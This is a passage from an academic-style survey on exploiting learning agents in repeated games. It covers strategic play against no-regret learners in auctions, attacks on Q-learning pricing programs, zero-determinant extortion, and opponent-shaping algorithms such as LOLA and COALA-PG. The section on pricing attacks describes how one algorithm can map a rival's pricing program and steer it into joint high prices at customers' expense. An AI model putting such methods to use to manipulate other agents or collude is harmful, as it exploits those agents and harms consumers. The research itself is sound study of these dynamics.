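Deng and colleagues prove that a single schedule fixed in advance can come arbitrarily close to the best value of this control problem against every mean-based learner, so the exploiter doesn't have to watch the learner. They also prove that no fixed schedule can guarantee more than that value. They leave open how to compute the best schedule, but conjecture that it either has no more stages than the learner has actions or repeats a cycle with no more stages than that.

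### Selling to a buyer who learns

The first result of this kind came from auctions. Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's value for the item changes at random from round to round, and the buyer chooses its bids with a no-regret rule that keeps separate scores for each value.

In one example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 the remaining quarter, so its average value is 1/2. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller 1/4 a round on average, and no other fixed price earns more.

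Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free during the first half of the game and costs 1 during the second half. The buyer's reaction depends on its value:

| Value | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gains 1 a round | breaks even, so keeps bidding 1 |
| 1/2 | gains 1/2 a round | loses 1/2 a round, so the score reaches 0 only at the end |
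| 1/4 | gains 1/4 a round | loses 3/4 a round, so the buyer stops two-thirds of the way through the game |

Between rounds T/2 and 2T/3, the buyer pays 1 in every round, which brings in T/6. In the last third, it pays 1 only when its value is 1/2 or 1, which is half the time, bringing in another T/6. The seller's total is T/3, a third more than any fixed price would earn.

The seller can take more by adding other bids that are free at first and overpriced later. Braverman and colleagues time them so that a mean-based buyer buys in nearly every round, whatever its value, and ends up with almost no surplus. The seller's revenue then approaches the item's full average value, which is 1/2 per round in the example. The same schedule works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know the distribution or the buyer's past bids. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends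 the full-revenue result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

Unlike the learner in the three-column game, this buyer can lose a lot compared with ordinary trade. A fixed price of 1/4 would have left it a surplus of 1/4 a round, though a fixed price of 1 would have left it nothing. Even under full extraction, the buyer gets no less than the 0 it could guarantee by never bidding.

The buyer pays 1 for something worth 1/2, hundreds of times in a row. Braverman and colleagues argue that this looks foolish only to someone who knows the price schedule, because the buyer cannot tell whether the high prices are permanent or an anomaly. But the buyer has a useful clue in its own record, since it has already learned to stop bidding when its value is 1/4, even though it keeps buying when its value is 1/2. If a learner also compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it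 does at lower values, the seller makes no lasting gain over the best fixed price.

The scheme also depends on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth to it. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its bid, overbidding never helps, so a buyer can rule it out. The seller can still gain by lowering its minimum price over time. In the same example, suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first third of the game. When the buyer values the item at 1, it learns to bid 1/2. Bidding 1/4 would later gain it 3/4 a round instead of 1/2, but that bid gained nothing in the first third, and its total catches up only in the last round, so the buyer keeps bidding 1/2. The seller earns 7/24 a round, or about 0.29, compared with 0.25 from a fixed price and 0.33 from the free-item scheme.

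How much an opponent can take from a mean-based learner also depends on the game. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) considers a rival bidder instead of the seller. If the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, the rival cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against any mean-based learner. If the learner's value is private and varies from round to round, the rival can earn much more than that in some auctions.

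Braverman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that most bidders in Bing's search advertising auctions behaved like low-regret learners. This makes the model relevant to real markets, but bidders with low regret don't necessarily follow a mean-based rule. The evidence also covers only the bidders' behaviour, so it doesn't show that anyone exploited them.

### What the exploiter has to compute and know

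An exploiter who knows the game and the learning rule may still be unable to find its best schedule. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can always come close to the exploiter's best total against a learner who uses exponential weights, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of T. In the hard cases the shortfall is proportional to T, so the shortfall per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

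The proof builds games that contain a version of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In this version, the distance between any two cities is 1 or 2. A nearly optimal series of moves in the game could be used to find a nearly shortest trip, and earlier work had shown that finding a trip within about 0.2% of the shortest is hard in general.

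This hardness result gives learners only limited protection. The number of actions in the hard games grows with the number of rounds, so the proof doesn't cover a small game like the one with three columns. Assos and colleagues also list special cases with efficient methods, including games with two actions per player and some auctions and contracts. An exploiter can also settle for its Stackelberg value instead of the best schedule, and it can compute that value by solving a few small linear programs.

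An exploiter that knows its own payoffs but not the learner's may not get even that much. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. The exploiter knows that it is playing one of the two, but not which. Whatever method it uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short of its Stackelberg value in one of the games by an amount proportional to T.

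The result is a worst case, because the learner's rule can be chosen in response to the exploiter's method. An exploiter that knows more about the rule can first explore until it can estimate reasonably well which reply the learner prefers against each mix of moves. It then commits to a strategy far enough inside the region where the learner prefers the wanted reply that small errors in the estimate don't matter. As long as exploration takes a vanishing share of the rounds, the exploiter averages close to its Stackelberg value. Zhang and colleagues show that this works against a two-action learner that raises its payoff with every step, and against a family of gradient learners with known step sizes.

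Blum and Dutz's exploiter did not need to know the payoffs because it knew the game was symmetric and zero-sum. In a mixed-motive game, the learner could have any preferences, and a no-regret learner can make some misleading moves as long as the total payoff it loses by making them grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

Several learners are also harder to exploit than one. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes two learners who want to coordinate with each other, and an exploiter who cares which way they do it. The usual Stackelberg value for several followers assumes that they respond to the exploiter's commitment with a Nash equilibrium among themselves. In one of D'Andrea's games, that value is 0 even if the learners choose the equilibrium that is worst for the exploiter. But they can also fall into a three-round cycle in which they have no regret and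 the exploiter loses 1/3 a round. The exploiter can still secure a weaker value, which allows for correlation between the learners' moves, if each learner's regret is low when measured separately over the rounds in which it played each action.

### Attacks on pricing algorithms

Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, simulated an attack on the kind of software many online sellers use to set prices. They targeted three published pricing programs based on Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Each program trained against a copy of itself and stopped learning before it faced the attacker. Because the attack exploited a fixed policy, it provides little evidence about learners that keep their regret low.

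The attacker did not know its competitor's rule at the start. It varied its own price, recorded how the competitor reacted, and built a map from each pair of prices to the competitor's next price. With 25 price steps, mapping every reachable pair took fewer than 1,800 rounds. The attacker then searched the map for the repeating sequence of prices that would earn it the most. In a second version, it searched for the sequence that maximised the two firms' joint profit. The table gives the average profits per round.

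| Market | Victim, selfish attack | Attacker, selfish attack | Each firm, joint-profit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seller gets all buyers, demand fixed | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Cheapest seller gets all buyers, demand falls with price | 0 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Buyers respond only partly to price | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

The selfish attack earns more, but the victim will probably change its software when its profits collapse. When Rocher and colleagues let the victim retrain, it recovered high profits, and repeated rounds of attack and retraining gradually lowered profits overall. The victim has no such reason to intervene in the joint-profit attack, because both firms earn more than they would in competition, at their customers' expense. Rocher and colleagues warn that competition law might not cover this practice, because one firm does it without any agreement with the other.

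Later work supports the finding that frozen pricing programs are exploitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) examined pairs of Q-learning programs that had learned to keep prices high. The best possible deviation against each frozen program raised profits by 17.5% on average, although a price cut lasting one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. This result challenges earlier researchers' conclusion that these programs deter price cuts by punishing them.

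It is less clear how common such victims are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that standard learning algorithms often converge to competitive prices when the firms sell identical goods, and that the high prices in Q-learning studies depend heavily on the set-up. A rival has little to gain by undercutting a program that always prices near cost.

Low-regret learners can also end up charging high prices even when the opponent's strategy is simple. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) studies a market in which the cheaper seller gets the sale. One firm can draw its price at random from a fixed distribution in every round. In the paper's example, the other firm can earn an average of at least 1/5 a round by charging 1/2, so it has no reason ever to charge less than 1/5. A no-regret learner discovers this, so prices stay above the competitive level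 and both firms keep a substantial share of the profits. Braverman and colleagues had asked whether a learner could ever benefit from being exploitable, and in this market it does, at the customers' expense.

How much an opponent can take also depends on how fast each side learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. If undercutting is more profitable against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, a firm that speeds up its own learning slows its rival's convergence and can exploit the rival for longer. If undercutting is more profitable against a low-priced rival, faster learning by one firm also speeds up the other, so moderate speeds can be an equilibrium.

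Regulators could look for manipulation in the sellers' own data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit that checks whether a seller's prices were close to the best available under the market conditions it faced. Hartline's later review counts a seller who best-responds to a rival's high price as competitive, but not the rival who commits to that price. By that standard, the learner in the market with random prices should pass an audit, and the firm that steered it should fail.

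## How does extortion work in repeated dilemmas, and when does it fail?

An exploiter cannot profit from a no-regret learner in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A low-regret learner defects almost every time, so its opponent's average payoff is about 0 at best. But some learners adjust a policy (a rule for reacting to earlier moves) based on its payoff over many rounds. Such a learner can discover that cooperating raises its payoff if the opponent reciprocates. The opponent can then reciprocate just enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the learner, and take most of the gains.

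### Forcing a fixed ratio

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, and extortion is one kind. An extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the victim's surplus, and this multiple is called the extortion factor.

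To enforce a factor of 3 in the game above, the extortioner never cooperates after the victim defects, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after the victim cooperates. If the victim cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 5y/7 of them in the long run. Their average payoffs are

extortioner: 2y − 5y/7 = 9y/7

victim: 2 × 5y/7 − y = 3y/7

The extortioner earns three times as much as the victim, however often the victim cooperates and whenever it does so. A victim who always cooperates gets 3/7 a round, or about 0.43, and the extortioner gets 9/7, or about 1.29. The victim earns less than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation but more than the 0 from mutual defection. Each extra act of cooperation lowers the victim's payoff by 1 and returns 2 with probability 5/7, for an average net gain of 3/7, so a learner that maximizes only its own payoff learns to cooperate.

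A short proof in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, explains why this works, and the proof also extends to other payoffs. It tracks the extortioner's probability of cooperating from one round to the next, counting the move the extortioner has just made as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection.

| Extortioner's move, victim's move | Extortioner's payoff minus 3 × victim's payoff | Extortioner's probability of cooperating, this round → next |
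|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 → 5/7 |
| cooperate, defect | −1 − 6 = −7 | 1 → 0 |
| defect, cooperate | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 → 5/7 |
| defect, defect | 0 | 0 → 0 |

In every row, the probability changes by one-seventh of the number in the middle column. A probability stays between 0 and 1, so its changes can't add up to more than 1 in either direction. The middle-column numbers, added up over all rounds, therefore have an expected total between −7 and 7, however long the game lasts. After 700 rounds, the extortioner's expected average payoff is within 0.01 of three times the victim's.

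Press and Dyson originally wrote the long-run payoffs as determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables. One column of the table depends only on the extortioner's strategy. By making this column match another, the extortioner makes the determinant zero, which fixes the relation between the payoffs. They also show that a longer memory does not help the victim, because against an opponent who reacts only to the last round, any strategy with a long memory gets the same average results as some strategy with a short one.

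A player can also use this method to fix the other player's payoff. A player who cooperates with probability 3/4 after the other cooperates and 1/4 after the other defects keeps the other's average payoff at 1/2 a round, whatever the other does. No player can fix its own payoff this way. Press and Dyson suggest that a player could switch slowly between such strategies to reward almost any pattern of behaviour, and so guide how the other player's strategy develops.

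An extortioner can't demand an unlimited share, because the victim needs a reason to cooperate. As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best payoff in this game approaches 3/2 and the victim's approaches 0. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against a learner that took small steps toward higher payoffs. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1, 0 and −1. In all ten runs they plot, the extortioner ended up with its maximum of 3.94 a round and the learner with 1.59. They did not prove that every such learner would give in.

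### Shaping another agent's learning

Press and Dyson found extortion with algebra, but learning algorithms can also find it. A naive learner treats its opponent as fixed and adjusts its policy to raise its payoff. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, in which the learner also accounts for how its policy will affect the opponent's next learning step.

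Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' long-run payoffs, and θ₁ and θ₂ the numbers that determine their policies. LOLA first predicts the opponent's step as η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the opponent's learning rate. It then adjusts θ₁ to do well after that step instead of before it:

change in θ₁ ∝ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second term multiplies how much a change in the opponent's policy is worth to the agent by how much the agent influences that change.

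Suppose the LOLA agent cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperates and never after it defects, while the opponent cooperates in a share y of the rounds. The agent earns (2 − p)y and the opponent earns (2p − 1)y. A naive agent would treat y as fixed and lower p, because cooperating reduces its own payoff. But a higher p gives the opponent a stronger reason to cooperate. LOLA accounts for this by changing p in proportion to −y + 2η(2 − p), where η is the opponent's learning rate. If p is 0.6 and both y and η are 0.5, the two terms are −0.5 and 1.4, so LOLA raises p.

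Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA when it had full knowledge of the opponent's policy. Each payoff in their game was 2 lower than the corresponding payoff above, so the table adds 2 to their results.

| Pair of agents | First agent's payoff per round | Second agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA, naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA, LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA, second-order LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

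LOLA earned about 1.6 times as much as the naive learner, but the naive learner still did far better than it would have against another naive learner. Two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, did no better than ordinary LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested only exploiters that improve by small gradient steps, and they expected that a broader search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

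LOLA also needs the opponent's policy, or an estimate of it. In a game where two agents collect coins, an agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents that knew each other's policies took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the policies from behaviour. LOLA also treats every opponent as naive, even another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

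*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which looks further ahead by treating an opponent's whole learning run as one long game. In each step of this larger game, M-FOS chooses a policy, the two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent updates its policy. Over many learning runs, M-FOS learns which series of policies brings the highest total payoff across all the steps.

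M-FOS can therefore accept losses early in a run to influence what the opponent learns later. It doesn't need a formula for the opponent's learning rule, although in the prisoner's dilemma experiments it could see the opponent's current policy. In runs of 100 updates, it learned zero-determinant extortion against naive learners and learned to exploit LOLA.

Advantage Alignment, a later method, simplifies the update by avoiding the derivative through the opponent's learning step. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average. The method makes actions with a high advantage for the opponent more likely if the game has been going better than expected for the agent, and less likely if it has been going worse. The agent rewards behaviour that has benefited it, much as tit-for-tat does.

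### When extortioners meet

An extortioner depends on the other player to keep cooperating. If two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each one's probability of cooperating is only 5/7 of the other's in the previous round. Even if both start by cooperating, that probability falls to 3.5% ten rounds later. In the long run, both earn only the mutual-defection payoff.

But if both are still learning, this deadlock can lead to cooperation. Each rewards the other for cooperating more, so each has a reason to soften its policy. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, with the same payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their agents react to the previous round, and the learning-aware ones also take account of how their opponents learn. The outcome depended on whom the learning-aware agents trained against.

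| Training partners | Result |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | Extortion, even if the learning-aware agent starts by always defecting |
| First naive learners, then another learning-aware agent | Extortion, followed by cooperation |
| A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents | Cooperation among the learning-aware agents |
| Learning-aware agents only, from the start | Mutual defection |

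An agent that plays against naive learners learns that its own behaviour can make others cooperate, and it moves from defection toward extortion. Other learning-aware agents do not give in to extortion during a game, so playing against them moves it toward cooperation. Without naive learners in the group, no agent sees another learn, and all of them keep defecting. Lu and colleagues had earlier trained M-FOS in a similar sequence, first against naive learners, which they then gradually replaced with copies of M-FOS.

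Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's cooperation in the same way. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's current policy. After a few simulated learning steps, this learner still resembles the real opponent, which may itself be an extortioner. If LOLA simulates many steps, the learner has time to give in to extortion, and LOLA learns to extort it. Two LOLA agents that each simulated 20 steps tried to extort each other and earned little. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, that learner gave in.

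They also developed COALA-PG to train agents that can't see their opponents' policies or learning rules. The agent is a neural network that remembers its own and its opponent's moves across many games. A typical naive learner updates its policy on a batch of games played in parallel, so a single move has only a small effect on that update. But the update changes the learner's play in every later game. COALA-PG therefore credits each move with the later payoffs from the whole batch, whereas M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game.

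COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. Against naive learners, they first encouraged cooperation and then took advantage of it toward the end, much as an exploiter steers a mean-based learner's scores before exploiting the learner. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of network with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting. Cooperation between learning-aware agents therefore depends on details of the training method as well as on who is in the group.

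In a second game, two agents harvested apples, which grew faster when somebody cleaned a nearby river. Naive learners did more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents that shaped them. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods, partly because both sides spent less time freezing each other.

### Winning matches but earning little

In a prisoner's dilemma with ordinary payoffs, an extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but it may still earn little. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament of 204 strategies with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

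| Strategy | Matches won | Average payoff per round | Rank by payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner with a factor of 3 | 86% | 1.81 | 202 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Top scorer | 23% | 2.94 | 1 |

The extortioner and its opponent both defected in 69% of rounds. The highest-scoring strategies cooperated with one another but extorted weaker opponents, so selective extortion can be part of a successful strategy.

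The same problem limits extortion in evolving populations. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners do not prevail in large populations where successful strategies spread, because the more common they become, the more often they meet each other. Extortion can last if the two sides belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes inside them, and one adapts more slowly than the other. The faster side gains at first, but then learns to cooperate with an opponent that hardly changes. In one simulation, the slower side ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

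An extortioner is also tempted to abandon extortion once its victim always cooperates, because it would then score 2 a round by always defecting, instead of 9/7. But a victim that keeps learning would respond by defecting too, so the extortioner has to keep extorting to preserve its gains.

### People often refuse

People do not always accept the terms that would earn them the most money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 people each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The participants did not know what kind of opponent they faced or how many rounds they would play. A lone defector got 50 cents, mutual cooperators got 30 each, mutual defectors got 10 each, and a lone cooperator got nothing.

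Half the participants faced extortionate programs. The others faced generous programs, which never earned more than the participant except by chance in a finite game. Participants in both groups could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

Participants cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 68% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but they averaged only 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, while the generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with 1 of the 30 people facing generous programs.

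The stronger extortioner was a program with an extortion factor of 3. Against a participant who always cooperated, it would have earned 37 cents a round and the participant about 19. The program actually averaged 19 cents and the participants about 13. By not cooperating fully, participants lost about 6 cents a round and cost the program about 18. They may not have known how much money they were giving up.

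Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski think that many participants wanted a fair outcome, and more than half of participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. They reject the idea that 60 rounds were too few to learn the best response as the full explanation, because the generous programs gave similar financial rewards for cooperating. But the generous programs were also easier to learn from, because they started by cooperating and always continued after mutual cooperation. The extortioners started by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a participant had to cooperate first, at a loss, to find out that cooperation paid. The experiment therefore can't fully separate a dislike of unfairness from slow learning.

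Later experiments found conditions in which extortion works better. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some human players could win a €10 bonus for outscoring their opponents, and they kept extorting even when their opponents punished them. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than generous players. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports that people readily adopt extortion when one side has more strategic power.

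Refusal also makes less sense if the extortioner can't change. Press and Dyson say that a victim who can influence the extortioner is playing an ultimatum game, and can reject an unfair offer in the hope of a better one. But if the extortioner's strategy is fixed, refusing lowers the victim's payoff without any prospect of a better offer. Consistent with this, earlier experiments reviewed by Chen and Fu found that people may stop punishing an extortioner they know is a preprogrammed computer.

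### Making fairness the best reply

The victim can counter extortion by fixing its own strategy and letting the extortioner learn. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if an extortioner playing against it earns less the higher it sets its extortion factor. The extortioner therefore earns the most by lowering the factor to 1, which splits the gains equally.

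One unbending strategy for the game above always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2/7 after the other player defects. Each time the extortioner defects, it gains 1 but reduces its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by 5/7. The average loss is 10/7, so defecting lowers its total payoff. The table compares the average payoffs per round from this strategy and from yielding (always cooperating).

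| Extortion factor | Extortioner, if victim yields | Victim who yields | Extortioner, if victim is unbending | Unbending victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Raising the extortion factor increases the extortioner's payoff against an opponent who yields but lowers it against one who doesn't. With a factor of 3, the extortioner still receives three times the unyielding opponent's payoff, but it would do better to accept an equal split.

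An unbending strategy can also influence players that are not extortioners. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), also by Chen and Fu, considers a learner that reacts only to its opponent's last move. Against one family of unbending strategies, the learner always earns its highest possible payoff by returning every act of cooperation, as long as the benefit of cooperation is at least about 1.62 times its cost (in the game above, it is twice the cost). But a learner that starts close to constant defection may get stuck there, because it improves in small steps and the first steps toward cooperation may lower its payoff. Other unbending strategies avoid this problem.

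Extortion can backfire more severely if a lone defector and a lone cooperator together earn less than two defectors. This happens if the lone cooperator's payoff in the game above falls from −1 to −3. Suppose an extortioner with a factor of 3 meets "win-stay, lose-shift" in this changed game, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The extortioner still forces its payoff to be three times its opponent's, but both payoffs are negative, so it loses about 0.52 a round while its opponent loses about 0.17.

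### The price of refusing

Refusing extortion lowers a player's payoff at first, and raises its total only if the extortioner changes its behaviour. At an extortion factor of 3, an unbending player earns 0.25 a round, about 0.18 less than the 0.43 it would get by yielding. If the extortioner switches to a fair split, the unbending player earns 1 a round, about 0.57 more than by yielding. In a 100-round game, refusing gives the higher total if the extortioner gives in before about round 76.

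The victim usually doesn't know whether the extortioner will change. Suppose the extortioner will either switch to a fair split after 20 rounds or never switch. Over 100 rounds, refusing earns 85 in the first case and 25 in the second, while yielding earns about 43 in both. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a switch is more than about 30%. Always defecting until the extortioner switches earns 0 per round before the switch instead of 0.25, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 54%. A player using grim trigger, which defects permanently after the opponent's first defection, also gives up the benefits of a later switch.

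The victim also has to resist convincingly. A learner that keeps adjusting its policy to raise its payoff will drift toward cooperating with a fixed extortioner, because yielding earns 0.18 more each round. Chen and Fu acknowledge that players may stop resisting too soon and may struggle to recognise extortion from a limited number of moves. In simulations where both sides adapt, an unbending player can still bring about a fair outcome if it keeps some of its original resistance.

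## Why do outcomes differ between zero-sum and mixed-motive games?

Refusing an extortioner costs both players money, which is possible only because their interests partly coincide. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gives up goes to the other, which limits both what an exploiter can take from a careful learner and how the learner can fight back.

### The proof for constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to the same number C in every outcome. A zero-sum game is the case where C is 0. If the game's value to the exploiter is V, the learner's security value is C − V. Deng and colleagues prove that the exploiter cannot average more than V in the long run against a no-regret learner.

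1. Count how often the exploiter made each move. These frequencies form a mixed strategy, and each fixed action of the learner would have earned, on average, exactly what it earns against that mixed strategy.
2. Against any mixed strategy, the learner has some action that pays at least its security value. The best fixed action would therefore have earned at least T(C − V).
3. The learner fell short of that action by at most R, so it earned at least T(C − V) − R.
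4. The two players' totals add up to TC, so the exploiter earned at most TV + R.

Against a no-regret learner, the exploiter's average excess, R/T, therefore shrinks toward zero.

Only the fourth step depends on the payoffs being opposed. In any game, a low-regret learner earns at least its security value minus its regret. But in a mixed-motive game, this lower bound on the learner's payoff does not limit how much the exploiter can earn. In the three-column game, the learner earned exactly its security value of 0, while the exploiter earned 900.

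### What a zero-sum exploiter can still take

The proof allows the exploiter to gain up to R, which can be a lot of money in a short game. Hartline's bound on regret per round is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1, this gap is 2, so the bound over n rounds is 4√(ln 3 / n) per round. Over 1,000 rounds, this allows an expected loss of 0.133 per round, or 133 in total. Over 100,000 rounds, the allowed loss falls to 0.0133 per round, but the total rises to 1,326.

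Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, work out how much of this an exploiter can collect. Their learner uses exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights, with learning speed η (e^η replaces the earlier 1 + ε).

In an idealised zero-sum game where both players adjust continuously, the exploiter's total depends only on the learner's final scores, and those scores depend only on the exploiter's average mix of moves. The exploiter therefore gains nothing from varying its mix over time and can do no better than to play one well-chosen mix throughout. Over the whole game, it earns at most ln(m)/η above the game's value, where m is the number of actions the learner has.

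The exploiter earns this surplus because the learner needs time to find out which actions are bad. Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, "forfeit", which always loses 1. The exploiter plays the three ordinary moves with equal probability, so the learner breaks even on average with every move except forfeit. The learner starts by forfeiting a quarter of the time and gradually stops. In the continuous version, its total loss approaches ln(4/3)/η, which is about 29 if η is 0.01.

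In a real game, the learner adjusts only between rounds, and this delay gives the exploiter a second source of profit. An exploiter who alternates heads and tails in matching pennies, as it would against follow the leader, wins tanh(η)/2 a round on average, or about η/2. Assos and colleagues show that playing in rounds instead of continuously adds at most η/2 a round when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The exploiter gains nothing in the continuous version of matching pennies, so alternating is close to the best possible attack.

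Changing the learner's speed to reduce one kind of loss increases the other. The table gives the totals over 10,000 rounds, assuming the learner sees the exploiter's probabilities in the forfeit game.

| Learning speed η | Loss to alternation in matching pennies | Loss from the forfeit option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 498 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 29 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 288 |

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds the same trade-off in a wide family of rules that includes exponential weights and a common form of gradient learning. Losses while the learner abandons bad actions are proportional to 1/η, and losses to alternation are proportional to ηT. Setting η near 1/√T (0.01 here) balances the two, and the learner's total loss then grows like √T. Alternation works only if at least two of the learner's actions tie as best replies to the exploiter's safe strategy. In zero-sum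 games with randomly drawn payoffs, the exploiter can profit this way with high probability.

None of these limits protects a learner that stops tracking its payoffs. Suppose a learner in matching pennies tosses a fair coin for 20 rounds while it studies its opponent, then commits to the best reply to what it saw for the remaining 980. The exploiter can show heads for the first 20 rounds, breaking even on average, then switch to tails and win the other 980. The learner would have broken even on average if it had kept tossing the coin. The deceived column player had a similar problem, because it acted on a belief about the matrix and saw no payoffs that could have corrected it.

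Follow the leader is a poor learning rule, but it resists this trick. If the exploiter shows heads for 20 rounds, the learner wins 20. When the exploiter switches to tails, the learner keeps showing heads until the counts of heads and tails are level, and once more on the tie-break, so it loses 21. In a zero-sum game, the learner wins whatever the exploiter loses while teaching it, and a learner that keeps updating later loses only slightly more than it won. The exploiter makes large gains against learners that stop updating, or by switching as soon as the counts are level.

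### Planning ahead

An exploiter in a zero-sum game gains little by planning ahead. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, a second 2026 article by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, considers an exploiter who plays the best reply to the learner's current probabilities in every round. This earns at least V per round. No plan can earn more than TV + R in total, so this strategy finishes within R of the best one. In matching pennies, it leads the exploiter to alternate between the two actions without planning ahead.

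In mixed-motive games, the same short-sightedness can lose most of the gains, and a good plan may be very hard to find. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the earlier hardness result for exponential weights to a broad class of mean-based rules and show that letting the exploiter randomise doesn't help.

The proof uses games in which the exploiter can profit from one of the learner's actions only after building up that action's score. Each build-up permanently changes other scores, which blocks the exploiter from profiting from certain other actions. To do well, the exploiter has to choose many actions that don't block one another. This is equivalent to finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked, which is a standard hard problem. As with the earlier result, the exploiter's problem may still be easy in small games.

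### How much memory does it take to outplay someone?

A learner that tracks its regret needs to keep totals for the whole game, and some players can't remember that much. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991 working paper, published 1993) measures memory by the number of states in a simple machine. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for each move it might have to copy. In the paper, each player picks a machine, possibly at random, before an endlessly repeated zero-sum game begins.

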